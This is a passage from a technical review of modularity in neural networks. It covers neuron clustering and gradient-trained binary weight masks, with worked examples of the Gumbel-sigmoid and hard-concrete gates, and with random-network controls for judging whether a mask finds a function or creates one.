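| Perceptron, MNIST | 2.13 | 1.12 | 0.91 | 0.70 | 1.32 | 1.00 |
| Small convolutional, MNIST | 1.29 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.53 | 1.10 | 1.00 |
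| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 1.50 | 0.68 | 2.12 | 0.41 | 1.46 | 0.87 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 2.54 | 1.21 | 0.49 | 0.79 | 1.72 | 1.04 |
| VGG-19, ImageNet | – | – | – | – | 1.91 | 1.06 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 1.42 | 0.93 | 1.13 | 0.96 | – | – |

Hod and colleagues also clustered each layer separately and repeated both procedures with the graph of activations, which makes four clusterings per network. For accuracy drops, the Fisher statistic was significantly above chance in 19 of the 20 combinations of network and clustering, but the effect measure was below 1 in 13 of them. So some clusters are unusually important, but the typical cluster is often no more important than a random group. VGG-16 was the clearest exception, with effect measures above 1 for all four clusterings.

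The clusters mostly did not correspond to classes. The Fisher statistic for class range was significant in only two of the 20 combinations, both weight clusterings of the CIFAR-10 networks, and the effect measure was below 1 in all 20. In VGG-16, removing a cluster reduced accuracy more than removing a random group did, but the reduction varied less from class to class, so the small range there can't be explained by lesions doing little damage.

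Visualisation scores were significantly higher than chance in 15 of 20 combinations, though most of the differences were small. Output entropy was significantly lower than chance in only four. The clusters therefore seem to respond to input features that several classes share. For example, in perceptrons trained on the "diff" version of the halves task, where each image contains two digits, almost every first-layer cluster responded mainly to one half of the image, and did so more selectively than random groups. Reading the left digit is a sensible sub-task that is useful for every class.

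Clustering by weights did about as well as clustering by activations, which is surprising because the weight graph contains no information about how the network behaves on real images. In the accuracy-drop test, Fisher statistics were higher for weight clusters in the perceptrons and VGG-16, and higher for activation clusters in the small convolutional networks. Activation clusters had a large advantage only in the visualisation scores of the CIFAR-10 networks, where they scored 2.34 and 2.67, compared with 1.46 and 1.00 for weight clusters. Neurons that are active on the same images are probably easier to excite with a single image, so this test may favour activation clusters.

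### Copies, causes and effects

Redundant neurons could explain some of these results. Clustering tends to group near-copies of a neuron together because they have similar weights. Removing all the copies deletes whatever they compute, but removing a random group of neurons usually leaves some copies in place. A single image can also excite all the copies.

Hod and colleagues give two reasons to think redundancy is not the whole explanation. First, clustering neurons by activations should detect copies more easily than clustering by weights, yet it did not reliably find clusters that were more important or coherent. Second, VGG networks trained on CIFAR-10 without dropout or an L2 penalty should contain fewer copies, yet they still had important clusters. The second argument is weaker for clusters found from weights. Without regularisation, the Fisher statistics for accuracy drops in these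 clusters fell from 1.50 to 1.27 for whole-network clustering and from 1.15 to 0.94 for layer-by-layer clustering, although the effect measures rose.

Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, found direct evidence that dropout creates copies. They grouped neurons by similar behaviour in 249 small perceptrons trained on MNIST and scored the groupings with the modularity measure Q. Dropout raised Q more than either weight penalty did, although they had expected it to lower Q by spreading each function over many neurons. The number of clusters changed little, and Q rose because the neurons within each cluster became more alike. This may also explain the puzzling effect of dropout on n-cuts.

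Two neurons can behave similarly because the same inputs drive them or because they have similar effects on the output. In the same experiments, Lange and colleagues tried several measures of each kind of similarity. The measures based on inputs produced largely the same clusters as each other, as did those based on effects, but the clusters from the two kinds of measure had little in common, even within one layer of one network. The same difference appeared in untrained networks, and training reduced it only slightly. This may be why the clusters of Hod and colleagues did well on visualisation scores, which depend on what excites a group of neurons, and badly on class range, which depends on what the group affects.

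### Groups of neurons in language models

Later studies of language models usually group neurons by their activity instead of their weights. *Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers* (2023) reports that neurons specialised in the same function cluster together, and that disturbing such a cluster significantly affects its function.

Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models*, used a method from brain imaging to find groups of neurons that are active together. In GPT-2, switching off ten such groups, which together made up less than 2% of the neurons, reduced accuracy at judging the sentiment of film reviews from 92% to 54%. Switching off a random 15% of neurons left it at 91%. This shows that the groups are important, but not that each has its own function. In a larger model, Qwen2.5-3B, switching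 off groups of this kind reduced scores on all seven tasks to zero or nearly zero, because the model could no longer produce coherent answers.

Groups in language models do not necessarily match human categories either. Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025), in *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*, grouped the built-in components of Llama-2 models by the skills they support. Each group had a distinctive mix of skills, but the mixes did not follow psychological categories such as memory or language. Fine-tuning only the group associated with a skill gave no clear advantage over fine-tuning the same number of randomly chosen components.

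The strongest evidence for groups with specific functions comes from Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*. They ran Llama-3.1-8B on ten million prompts, estimated which neurons most influenced each prediction, and grouped the neurons that repeatedly mattered together. One group consists of six neurons in six layers. After "an", it promotes words that begin with a vowel. To test this group, they removed neurons and measured how much the model's next-word probabilities changed, using the KL divergence, which is zero when nothing changes. On prompts ending in "an", removing the six neurons gave a median divergence of 4.99, while removing six random neurons usually changed almost nothing. The median was 0.053 when they kept the six neurons and four others that matter for many kinds of prompt, but removed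 the rest of the 86,016 feedforward neurons in those layers.

Removing any one of the six neurons did almost no damage, so a search for single important neurons could have missed the group. Such groups account for only part of what the model does. A group of at most 128 neurons could explain the contribution of at least one layer on 10.3% of new prompts, and of twelve or more layers on 3.3%. The groups were identified from the model's behaviour, so it remains open whether clustering the weights would find them.

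### Shared neurons with separate weights

Before Hod and colleagues ran their tests, Csordás and colleagues had objected to the clusters found by Watanabe and by Filan and colleagues. They argued that neither connections nor activation statistics establish that a cluster has a function. They also argued that neurons are the wrong units to cluster, since several functions can share a neuron that merely passes signals along.

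Their example is the LSTM, a network that reads a sequence one step at a time and keeps a running state. Its gates are neurons that control what enters and leaves the state. Each gate receives the current input through one set of weights and the previous state through another. Suppose a gate computes g = 3x + 2s, where x is the input and s is the previous state, and that one function uses the gate when s is zero and another uses it when x is zero. Silencing g disables both functions, but setting the weight of 3 to zero disables only the first. A clustering of neurons must put g in one cluster, and lesioning that cluster would suggest that the two functions are not separate, even though they share no incoming weight.

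Comparing clusters with random groups of neurons partly answers the first objection, since it shows that some clusters matter more than chance would predict. The second objection mainly affects the negative results. If neurons are shared between functions, some weights may serve particular classes even though no clusters of neurons do.

Testing this requires disabling weights. Shi and colleagues silenced weights one at a time in a network trained on several tasks and recorded which tasks' outputs changed. When they kept only the weights that mattered for one task, the network still performed that task but did worse on the others. Silencing weights one at a time can miss those that substitute for each other, as the six neurons for "an" do. Csordás and colleagues instead trained a mask over all the weights at once.

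## How a weight mask is learned

Trying every mask to find the best one is impractical for large networks, because each additional weight doubles the number of possible masks. The six-neuron network has only eight weights and already allows 256. Csordás and colleagues instead use gradient descent, the same method of many small steps that trains the network itself. Gradient descent can't be applied directly to a mask, however, because it works by changing numbers slightly, and each entry of a mask is either zero or one.

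### The algorithm

The network trains first, in the ordinary way, and its weights then stay fixed. The experimenter chooses a target task that isolates the function of interest. This is normally a subset of the original training examples, so the network should already be able to perform it. For a network that both adds and multiplies, the target task could be the addition examples alone. Learning the mask then takes five steps:

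1. Give every weight wᵢ a trainable number, its logit lᵢ. The probability of keeping the weight is σ(lᵢ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Every logit starts at a value that gives a keep-probability of 0.9.
2. For each weight, draw two random numbers U₁ and U₂ between 0 and 1, and compute a soft sample, sᵢ = σ((lᵢ − log(log U₁ / log U₂)) / τ). This formula is the Gumbel-sigmoid, and τ is its temperature.
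3. Round sᵢ to a mask entry bᵢ, which is 1 if sᵢ is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise. Run the network on examples of the target task with wᵢbᵢ in place of each weight.
4. Add a penalty to the error on the task, giving loss = task error + λ(l₁ + l₂ + … + l_N), and change the logits a little in the direction that lowers this loss.
5. After many repetitions of steps 2 to 4, keep the weights whose keep-probability is above 0.5, which are those with positive logits, and remove the rest.

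Csordás and colleagues usually split each batch of examples into four parts and draw a separate mask for each part to make the gradients less noisy. In their arithmetic experiments, they trained the network for 20,000 steps and each mask for another 20,000.

### One weight on one pass

Take a weight of 3 with a logit of 2.197, so that its keep-probability is 0.9, and suppose the draws are U₁ = 0.2 and U₂ = 0.9. Their logarithms are −1.609 and −0.105. The ratio of these is 15.3, and its logarithm is 2.73. With τ = 1, the sample is

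s = σ(2.197 − 2.726) = σ(−0.529) = 0.37.

This is below 0.5, so the network runs without the weight on this pass.

The rounded samples have the right probability because s exceeds 0.5 exactly when U₁ is greater than U₂ raised to the power eˡ. Here eˡ is 9, and 0.9⁹ is 0.39, which is more than 0.2, so s is below 0.5. For a given U₂, the chance that U₁ exceeds U₂⁹ is 1 − U₂⁹, and averaging over U₂ gives 1 − 1/10, or 0.9. The same calculation gives σ(l) for any logit l. The temperature τ doesn't affect this probability, and Csordás and colleagues set it to 1 throughout.

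Rounding creates a problem for step 4. A tiny change in the logit almost never moves s across 0.5, so the slope of b is zero nearly everywhere and gradient descent gets no information. The straight-through estimator rounds when computing the output but ignores the rounding when computing the gradient. As a formula,

b = stop(round(s) − s) + s,

where stop(·) tells the software to treat what is inside as a constant when it computes gradients. The value of b is (0 − 0.37) + 0.37 = 0, but its slope with respect to the logit is the slope of s, which is s(1 − s)/τ, or 0.23.

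Suppose the task error falls at a rate of 0.5 per unit of weight restored. The weight is 3, so the gradient with respect to b is −1.5, and the gradient with respect to the logit is −1.5 × 0.23, or −0.35. Gradient descent therefore raises the logit, making the weight more likely to be present next time. This gradient is an approximation, but Csordás and colleagues point out that the approximation errors can't build up from layer to layer, since every path to a logit passes through only one rounding.

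The penalty adds λ to the gradient of every logit, which pushes them all down equally. A weight stays in the mask if the task gradient pushes its logit up strongly enough to compensate. The balance between these two gradients matters more than the absolute size of λ, because the optimiser, Adam, divides each gradient by its typical recent size. If only the penalty acts on a logit, Adam lowers it by about the learning rate at each step. At the rate of 0.01 used for the arithmetic masks, the logit would fall from 2.197 to zero in about 220 steps.

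The final threshold is usually safe because nearly all keep-probabilities end up close to 0 or 1. It failed in an early experiment with a language task, where the network represented each word by a needlessly long list of numbers. Many different sets of input weights would have worked equally well, so no single weight had a high keep-probability, and the threshold deleted the whole layer. Csordás and colleagues solved this by shortening the lists to 16 numbers.

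### Why the mask has to be binary

Letting mask entries take any value between 0 and 1 would avoid rounding, but such a mask could rescale the weights to produce a function the network never had. In the six-neuron network, a mask with entries of one third for a-h1 and b-h2, and 1 for everything else, turns all four input weights into 1. Both hidden neurons then compute a + b, and the output o1 = 3h1 + h2 becomes 4(a + b). The trained network gives 10a + 6b at this output, and no mask of zeros and ones can make it proportional to the sum. An "addition subnetwork" found this way would therefore mostly reflect the mask's rescaling.

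Binary masks limit this freedom but don't remove it, because deleting weights can also change what a network computes.

### Setting the penalty

If λ is too low, the mask keeps weights that the task doesn't need. Masks for different functions then overlap heavily by chance, which makes the network seem to have no modules or to share more weights between functions than it does. If λ is too high, the mask discards weights the task needs, and accuracy falls on the function the mask should isolate.

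Csordás and colleagues choose λ by training a mask on the full original task. They raise λ until performance drops, then lower it slightly until performance is adequate, for example above 95% of the original. They use the same value for the masks of the individual functions. In the addition and multiplication experiments, the measured sharing was not very sensitive to the exact value of λ. A value chosen for a network with five layers of 800 neurons also worked for one with five layers of 2,000.

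Even with a good λ, the result can be misleading, because it also depends on the size of the network. Networks that are too small for their task tend to share more weights, so heavy overlap may only mean that the network was too small.

### Hard-concrete gates

An older method comes from model compression, which aims to make a network smaller rather than to find out what its parts do. In *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L₀ Regularization*, Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2017) wanted to penalise the L₀ norm, the number of nonzero weights. Unlike the L₁ and L₂ penalties, this penalty does not shrink the weights that remain. They attached a random gate to each weight or group of weights, and trained the gates and weights together.

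Their gate starts from a soft sample much like the one above. The noise has the same distribution, although the formula uses only one random number, u:

s = σ((log u − log(1 − u) + l) / τ).

They then stretch s from the range 0 to 1 to the range −0.1 to 1.1, and clip whatever falls outside 0 to 1:

z = min(1, max(0, 1.2s − 0.1)).

The gate is exactly 0 for any s below 0.083 and exactly 1 for any s above 0.917. The s of 0.37 from the worked example gives a gate of 0.34, so the network would use about a third of the weight on that pass instead of none of it.

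Louizos and colleagues rejected the straight-through estimator because its gradients are biased, and unclipped soft samples because they never reach zero. Stretching and clipping the samples produces exact zeros, while values between 0 and 1 still provide a gradient. It also gives a simple formula for the probability that a gate is nonzero, σ(l + τ log 11). These probabilities sum to the expected number of active weights, and the penalty is λ times that sum. Csordás and colleagues instead penalise the sum of the logits, which has no such direct meaning. The gradient of the L0 penalty also shrinks for weights that are almost certain to be kept or removed, while the gradient of the logit penalty stays constant.

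After training, the method replaces the random gate with a fixed one, min(1, max(0, 1.2σ(l) − 0.1)), which can still lie between 0 and 1. Such intermediate values are harmless for compression but not for finding functions, for the reason just given. Subnetwork probing, which Cao, Sanh and Rush introduced in 2021, applies these gates to already trained models. *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025) uses this technique and applies a threshold to turn the final gates into zeros and ones.

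### Continuous sparsification

Savarese, Silva and Maire (2019), in *Winning the Lottery with Continuous Sparsification*, removed the randomness altogether. Each weight has a score s, and its mask entry during training is σ(βs). The sharpness β rises from 1 to a large value such as 200, which gradually turns the smooth sigmoid into a step. For two scores that happen to stay at 0.05 and −0.05, the mask entries would change as follows:

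| β | Score 0.05 | Score −0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| 14 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 200 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 |

The penalty is λ times the sum of the mask entries, and the final mask keeps every weight with a positive score. In practice, the number of weights that survive depends much more on the starting score than on λ. The sigmoid's final sharpness is a compromise, because a very steep sigmoid has almost no slope away from zero and the mask stops learning.

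Without noise, the same input and mask always give the same output, and the gradient is exact. But the network runs on partial weights for much of the training, so the mask can rely on rescaling them until the sigmoid becomes steep.

Savarese and colleagues compared their method, continuous sparsification, with hard-concrete gates by removing as many weights as possible from ResNet-20, an image classifier, while keeping its accuracy within 2% of the original. Continuous sparsification removed 94.4% of the weights and hard-concrete gates removed 13.6%. Hard-concrete gates did worse partly because of the switch from random to fixed gates. With the standard fixed gates, accuracy was sometimes no better than guessing when more than 90% of the weights were removed. Drawing several random masks and keeping the best one improved accuracy a lot. The weights trained along with the masks in these experiments,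 so the comparison doesn't show which method is better at locating functions in a fixed network.

In *Break It Down*, Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) used continuous sparsification on fixed networks because of its better pruning results. They masked only the weights, not the biases.

### What to measure with a finished mask

The simplest test is to run the masked network on the target task and on another task. The next is to invert the mask, which removes the subnetwork and keeps everything else, and run both tasks again. In the six-neuron network with its two channels, a mask for the channel from a to o1 keeps the four weights on that channel's paths. With an input of 1, the outputs are:

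| | a to o1 | b to o2 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole network | 10 | 10 |
| Mask for the first channel | 10 | 0 |
| Inverted mask | 0 | 10 |

The second row shows that the subnetwork is sufficient for the first channel but not the second. The third row shows that it is also necessary for the first channel but not the second. A subnetwork can be sufficient without being necessary. If a network contains two copies of a function, the penalty encourages the mask to keep only one, and the inverted network can still use the other.

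In *Break It Down*, Lepori and colleagues reduced the four accuracies to two differences. They subtracted accuracy on the other function from accuracy on the target function, once under the mask and once under the inverted mask. A separate module should give a positive difference under the mask and a negative one under the inverted mask. They trained their image networks without dropout, since dropout makes a network more resistant to removing a subnetwork. They also replaced batch normalisation, which rescales activations using averages collected from the whole network, because those averages are wrong for a subnetwork.

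Csordás and colleagues acknowledge that inverted masks work only when the functions use entirely separate weights. If addition and multiplication read their inputs through the same weights, inverting the addition mask removes those weights, and multiplication fails too, even if the weights that do the multiplying are intact. One remedy is to invert the mask only in the hidden layers.

Experimenters can also measure the overlap between two masks with the IoU or with intersection over minimum (IoMin), which is the number of shared weights divided by the size of the smaller set. Suppose that a network has 1,000 weights, one function uses 100 of them, and another uses 400 that include the same 100. The IoU is only 0.25, but the IoMin is 1 because the second function uses every weight that the first one uses. Random masks of these sizes would have an IoU of about 0.09 and an IoMin of about 0.4.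 Csordás and colleagues trust changes in accuracy more than either measure, because it is rarely clear how much overlap to expect.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) raises an objection that applies to all these measurements. If the removed weights don't matter, partly restoring some of them should also do no harm, but mask training never tests this. Suppose two removed weights contributed 5a and −5a to the same neuron. Removing both changes nothing, but restoring half of the first adds 2.5a. The paper argues that learned masks are very unlikely to survive such partial restoration, and that the subnetworks are therefore probably not faithful to how the network works. This is an argument, not an experimental result, but an experimenter could test any finished mask this way.

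### Masks for large models

A mask over all of a network's weights needs one logit per weight, which takes a lot of memory and compute in a language model. Experimenters can train fewer logits by masking only some layers, or by giving one logit to a whole neuron or attention head. *NeuroSurgeon* (Lepori, Pavlick and Serre, 2023) is a Python library that learns masks over weights or neurons in widely used models such as GPT-2 and BERT. It includes hard-concrete gates, continuous sparsification and a simple baseline that removes the smallest weights.

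Masks can also locate where a model computes an intermediate quantity, such as whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. In *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing* (2023), Lepori, Serre and Pavlick train masks over the neurons of a single attention or feedforward block. The loss is lower when the block's outputs are similar for sentences with the same value of that quantity and different for the others. They then invert the mask, which removes the subnetwork, to test whether the model's behaviour depends on it. They applied this method to GPT-2 Small and Medium.

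Other methods build the tests into the training. *Discovering Knowledge-Critical Subnetworks in Pretrained Language Models* (2023) uses random soft masks to search for the weights or neurons behind particular facts. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) extends this approach to masks over attention heads and neurons. Its masks are trained to select components that are necessary and sufficient for one fact in one kind of task, and whose removal does not affect other facts or other tasks.

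*Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models* (Wei, Dunbar and Penn, 2026) applies a similar idea to speech models, with masks over both weights and connections. The loss has three terms, which train the masked network to reproduce the right answers, the network under the inverted mask to assign equal probability to every answer, and the mask to be small. The second term favours subnetworks without spare copies elsewhere. But because the training aims for poor performance under the inverted mask, that performance is weaker evidence of a natural division than it would be for a mask trained only on the task.

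Several recent methods avoid choosing λ by trial and error. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, choose a target error on the task and look for the smallest set of neurons and other components that reaches it. They replace removed components with their average activations, not with zeros. *Cache Me If You Can* (2025) fixes the size instead, by setting a target fraction of zeros for its hard-concrete gates. This target rises gradually during training, and the penalty adjusts automatically to push the gates towards it. At the end, only the k gates with the highest logits stay open.

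In *Matryoshka attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) criticise older mask learning as unstable, dependent on careful tuning, and wasteful because each subnetwork size needs its own mask. Their method learns a single ranking that covers every size. At each training step it picks a random budget k and sets each component's mask entry to σ(sᵢ + c), where sᵢ is the component's score and c is chosen so that the entries add up to k. With three components whose scores are 2, 0 and −2, a budget of 1 gives entries of 0.71, 0.25 and 0.04, and a budget of 2 gives 0.96, 0.75 and 0.29. Training uses no size penalty and no rounding. Training separate masks at many sizes with the older methods took about 50 times as much compute. They also applied the method to the weights of Llama 3.1 8B, where the mask chooses between the values of a group of weights before and after fine-tuning, so removing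 a change restores the earlier values instead of setting the weights to zero.

In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Deleting Weights in LLM Post-Training*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) learned masks for the largest models so far, with up to 30 billion weights. They used the masks for a different purpose, to teach the models new skills. They put logits only on the gate projection, one of the weight matrices in each feedforward block, and used a sigmoid that sharpens during training, much like continuous sparsification. In an 8-billion-weight Llama model, deleting fewer than 0.05% of the weights raised accuracy on school mathematics problems from 60% to 84%, about as much as retraining every weight did.

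## Whether a mask finds a function or creates one

Mask training keeps each weight at its trained value or sets it to zero, whereas ordinary training can give a weight any value. But both learn from examples, using a loss and gradient descent, and each deletion can change what the network computes. The objection to saying that a mask finds a function is that choosing which weights to delete may be enough to build the function out of those available. If so, a masked network that adds correctly doesn't prove that the full network added in that way, or that it contained an adder at all.

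Suppose one input reaches one output by four parallel paths with random strengths 0.9, −0.4, 0.7 and −1.1. Together they multiply the input by 0.1. A mask that keeps only the first two paths multiplies it by 0.5, and one that keeps only the first and last multiplies it by −0.2. Four paths allow 16 masks and twenty allow more than a million, so with enough paths some mask will come close to almost any modest multiplier.

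### Masks on networks that never trained

In *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019) concluded that "masking is training". They studied a pruning method that trains a network, deletes the smallest weights, resets the others to their initial random values and trains again. At most pruning levels, the second training went better when the deleted weights were held at zero than when they were held at their initial values. Zhou and colleagues suspected that most of these weights had been shrinking during the first training, so that deletion moved them further in the same direction. They tested this by zeroing only the deleted weights that had moved towards zero, which worked as well as the original method or better. Zeroing only those that had moved away from zero did worse than zeroing none.

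In that case, a mask alone should be able to train a network. Zhou and colleagues tested this on networks with fixed random weights. Some masks kept the weights that had become large without changing sign in a trained copy of the network. They learned other masks by gradient descent, sampling the zeros and ones randomly. Guessing would give 10% accuracy.

| Network and images | Mask from a trained copy | Learned mask | Learned mask, adjusted weights | Trained weights |
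|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron, MNIST | 79.3% | 95.3% | 98.0% | 97.7% |
| 2 convolutional layers, CIFAR-10 | 22.3% | 64.4% | 66.0% | 69.2% |
| 4 convolutional layers, CIFAR-10 | 23.7% | 65.4% | 72.5% | 75.4% |
| 6 convolutional layers, CIFAR-10 | 24.0% | 65.3% | 76.5% | 78.3% |

The adjusted weights kept the signs of the random weights, but all the weights in a layer had the same magnitude, scaled up to compensate for the deleted ones. The plain learned masks are the clearest evidence because they only delete weights.

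Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, obtained similar results on ImageNet. Their method gives each random weight a score, keeps the 30% of weights with the highest scores in every layer, and adjusts the scores by gradient descent. In a Wide ResNet-50, an image classifier with 69 million weights, the resulting subnetwork of 20.6 million random weights reached 73.3% accuracy. A ResNet-34 with 21.8 million trained weights matched this accuracy, and a fully trained Wide ResNet-50 reached 78.1%. The masked network did best when the random weights differed only in sign within each layer, and reached 68.0% with normally distributed weights.

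Ramanujan and colleagues explain why such subnetworks exist with a counting argument. If a random subnetwork has probability q of being good enough, and there are S subnetworks, the chance that none is good enough is about (1 − q)^S. A network with 40 weights has about a trillion subnetworks, so even if only one in a billion were good enough, there would be roughly a thousand good ones. They treat subnetworks as independent, which is only an approximation because subnetworks share weights, but their experiments fit the argument. When they widened the network and kept the subnetwork the same size, accuracy rose, so having more weights to choose from helped in itself.

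Training can create a function from random weights without deleting any connections. *Slot Machines* (2021) reports 97.0% accuracy on MNIST for a network trained only by choosing between two fixed random values for each connection.

A mask's accuracy on its target task is therefore very weak evidence about the underlying network. However, these experiments don't show that masks usually create new functions in trained networks, where a working solution already exists.

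### Tests on trained networks

Csordás and colleagues give three reasons why their masks should behave differently from those of Zhou and colleagues. First, training has tuned the network's subnetworks to its task, which probably leaves fewer that do something very different. Second, the target task is part of the original training task, so the easiest way for a mask to score well is to keep the weights that already perform it. Third, masks on random networks did worse on harder tasks than on MNIST, and some of the tasks in their own study are considerably harder. The ImageNet result weakens the third reason, and the first is a conjecture about how many such subnetworks remain after training.

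Csordás and colleagues also tested directly whether a mask finds a function or creates one. They applied a finished mask to only about half of a network's layers, either those near the input or those near the output. If the mask had created a new function, the signals between its layers would probably differ from those in the original network, and the masked and unmasked layers would not work together. The tests covered several feedforward networks, an LSTM, a transformer and a convolutional network, on tasks that included arithmetic, translating commands into actions and classifying images. In almost every case, accuracy fell only slightly.

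The exception was a feedforward network with four layers of 2,000 neurons, trained to perform two separate additions. When Csordás and colleagues masked its early layers, its accuracy fell substantially but stayed well above the chance level of one in 10,000. They suggest that this oversized network combined several parallel routes to the answer. Masking the early layers would cut some routes in half, and the remaining halves would disturb the output. A version with layers of 800 neurons behaved like the other networks, which fits this explanation.

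Half-masking is good evidence that the masks did not rebuild these networks from scratch. It is weaker evidence about changes within the masked half, which could go unnoticed if the signals at the boundary stayed roughly the same. The exception also occurred in an oversized network, where the objection is strongest because there are more subnetworks to choose from.

Masks might also make two functions look separate when they share weights. To test this, Csordás and colleagues trained a network to compute a + b and c + d through separate inputs and outputs, then copied the input and output weights of the first addition to the second. The hidden layers then received the same signals for either pair of numbers, so both additions had to use the same hidden weights. Masks trained separately for the two additions overlapped almost perfectly in the hidden layers, but not in the first and last layers,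 where each addition had its own copy of the weights.

The method can therefore detect sharing where it exists, so low overlap elsewhere is not simply a fault of the method. But the test doesn't settle whether masks create functions. After the copying, both masks had to solve the same problem with the same hidden weights, so a stable procedure that built an adder from scratch might well use the same weights both times.

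### Repeating the tests on random models

In *Break It Down*, Lepori and colleagues addressed the objection by repeating their whole procedure on untrained networks. Their trained networks had to pick the odd one out of four images or sentences under a two-part rule, such as "one shape is inside the other and touches it". They looked for a subnetwork that handled one part of the rule but not the other.

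Masks on random networks produced such subnetworks too. For ResNet-50, the performance of the subnetworks alone did not differ significantly between trained and random networks at the 5% level for any of the six combinations of rule and part. Without further tests, the study's image results would not have been evidence of modules.

The inverted masks, which remove the subnetwork, were more informative. Removing a separate module should harm its own part of the rule and spare the other, but in random ResNet-50s accuracy fell to chance on both parts. In random copies of BERT-Small, a small language model, the network without the subnetwork often did better on the part the subnetwork was supposed to handle than on the other.

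Three of the six ResNet-50 results still did not differ significantly from those of random networks. They were the results for the two parts of the inside-and-touching rule and for the counting part of a rule that combined number with touching. These were also the three cases in which the inverted masks had shown no significant difference between the two parts in the trained networks, so the results that failed the control were already weak. The clearer results, including all those for language, did differ significantly from those of random networks.

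The comparison slightly favours the trained networks, though. Lepori and colleagues tried up to 24 mask settings for each trained network and kept the one whose inverted mask best separated the two parts. They reused these settings for the random networks without searching again. An untrained ResNet-50 is also a weak baseline in this test, because it presumably performs near chance with all its weights intact and so has no ability to preserve.

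### A mask compared with an added classifier

Researchers had the same problem earlier with probes, small classifiers trained on a network's activations. If a probe can predict a word's part of speech from the activations, either the network has already computed it or the probe has learned to do so itself. In *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021) proposed using masks instead, because a mask only removes weights and so has fewer ways to learn a task by itself.

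One study compared masks over the neurons of BERT, a language model with 110 million weights, with a probe that had one hidden layer. Both methods also trained a final classification layer. The tasks were to label parts of speech, find the grammatical links between words, and find names. The controls were a BERT with random layers but trained word embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent individual words) and a BERT with all its weights random.

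| Task | Method | Trained BERT | Random layers | All random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | Mask | 93.4 | 87.5 | 71.5 |
| | Probe | 90.3 | 86.5 | 69.2 |
| Grammatical links | Mask | 86.9 | 54.3 | 39.8 |
| | Probe | 76.7 | 54.1 | 42.8 |
| Names | Mask | 87.9 | 68.1 | 30.8 |
| | Probe | 84.8 | 69.4 | 53.3 |

The masks extracted more from the trained model in all three tasks. Cao and colleagues describe them as less able to learn a task on their own, but the table clearly supports this only for names in the fully random model. In the other comparisons on random models, the two methods score about the same, with the masks slightly higher for parts of speech.

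A single score can be misleading, as the 87.5 for parts of speech shows. That model's layers had learned nothing, but it kept its word embeddings, and knowing the word is often enough to guess its part of speech. The trained layers add about 6 points, raising the score to 93.4, while they add about 33 points for grammatical links, which depend on context.

Cao and colleagues measured how expressive each method was by the number of bits needed to write down its parameters. A mask entry takes one bit, while a probe parameter takes between 1 and 32, depending on the precision. With one mask entry for each of BERT's 72 large weight matrices, or 72 bits, the mask still did well on parts of speech and grammatical links. The probe's accuracy dropped sharply at around 20,000 bits. A mask with only 72 yes-or-no choices has little capacity to create a function, although the trained final layer adds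 some.

This argument depends on how fine the mask is. A mask over BERT's neurons has about 55,000 entries, and one over the individual weights of those matrices has about 42 million. The full-sized probe has about 1.2 million parameters, or at most 38 million bits. By this measure, a mask over single weights, as used by Csordás and colleagues, is more expressive than the probe it was meant to improve on. The size penalty restricts the mask in practice, but results on random networks show that it can still have considerable freedom.

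The positions of the kept weights provide evidence beyond accuracy. Cao and colleagues found that these weights were spread evenly across the layers of the random-layer model. In the trained model, they were concentrated in earlier layers for parts of speech, later layers for grammatical links and still later layers for names. Earlier work with probes had found the same order. Since the same procedure produced the masks in both models, the difference must come from the trained weights.

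### When a mask counts as evidence

A mask is evidence about a trained network only if masks learned in the same way on a random network perform worse. The relevant result is the difference in performance, and the search for good mask settings should be run separately for the random network. Resetting the network in stages, as Cao and colleagues did, also shows which trained parts a result depends on.

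Removing the subnetwork with the inverted mask should also damage the target function and largely spare others, but damage alone is not enough evidence that the mask found the function. Lepori and colleagues tested circuit probing, their method of searching for the neurons that compute an intermediate quantity, on a transformer trained to compute a² + b modulo 113. They searched for neurons that computed b², which the task doesn't need. The search failed, as it should have. The mask's output identified b² with 54.9% accuracy, where chance was 50%, while ordinary probes reached 100%. But removing the neurons this mask selected still destroyed the model's performance. In GPT-2, Lepori and colleagues therefore also removed random sets of the same number of neurons from outside the subnetwork, which did no harm.

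If removing a mask's weights does no damage, the result is ambiguous too, because the network may contain spare copies of the function. In the task with two additions, Csordás and colleagues inverted a mask in the hidden layers and left the input and output layers whole. The network still scored about 90% on both additions, including the one whose hidden weights they had removed.

Finally, the target task should be part of what the network learned to do, because training a mask on a new task can create a function the network didn't have. Cao and colleagues cite earlier work that taught an ImageNet classifier new tasks by learning only a binary mask, and Lu and colleagues used masks to improve language models at mathematics. *Break It Down* does not fully meet this condition. Its networks learned to reject an image in which one shape was inside the other without touching it, but the mask for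 "inside" was trained to make them accept it. Lepori and colleagues tested the finished masks on the original rule, but training the masks on a different rule makes the random-network control more necessary.

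## Specialisation: whether different functions use different weights

Two functions of a network can share all, some or none of their weights. Csordás and colleagues point out that the degree of specialisation has practical consequences. Retraining one function can't damage another that uses separate weights, but a network that reuses the same weights may lose an old ability while learning a new one.

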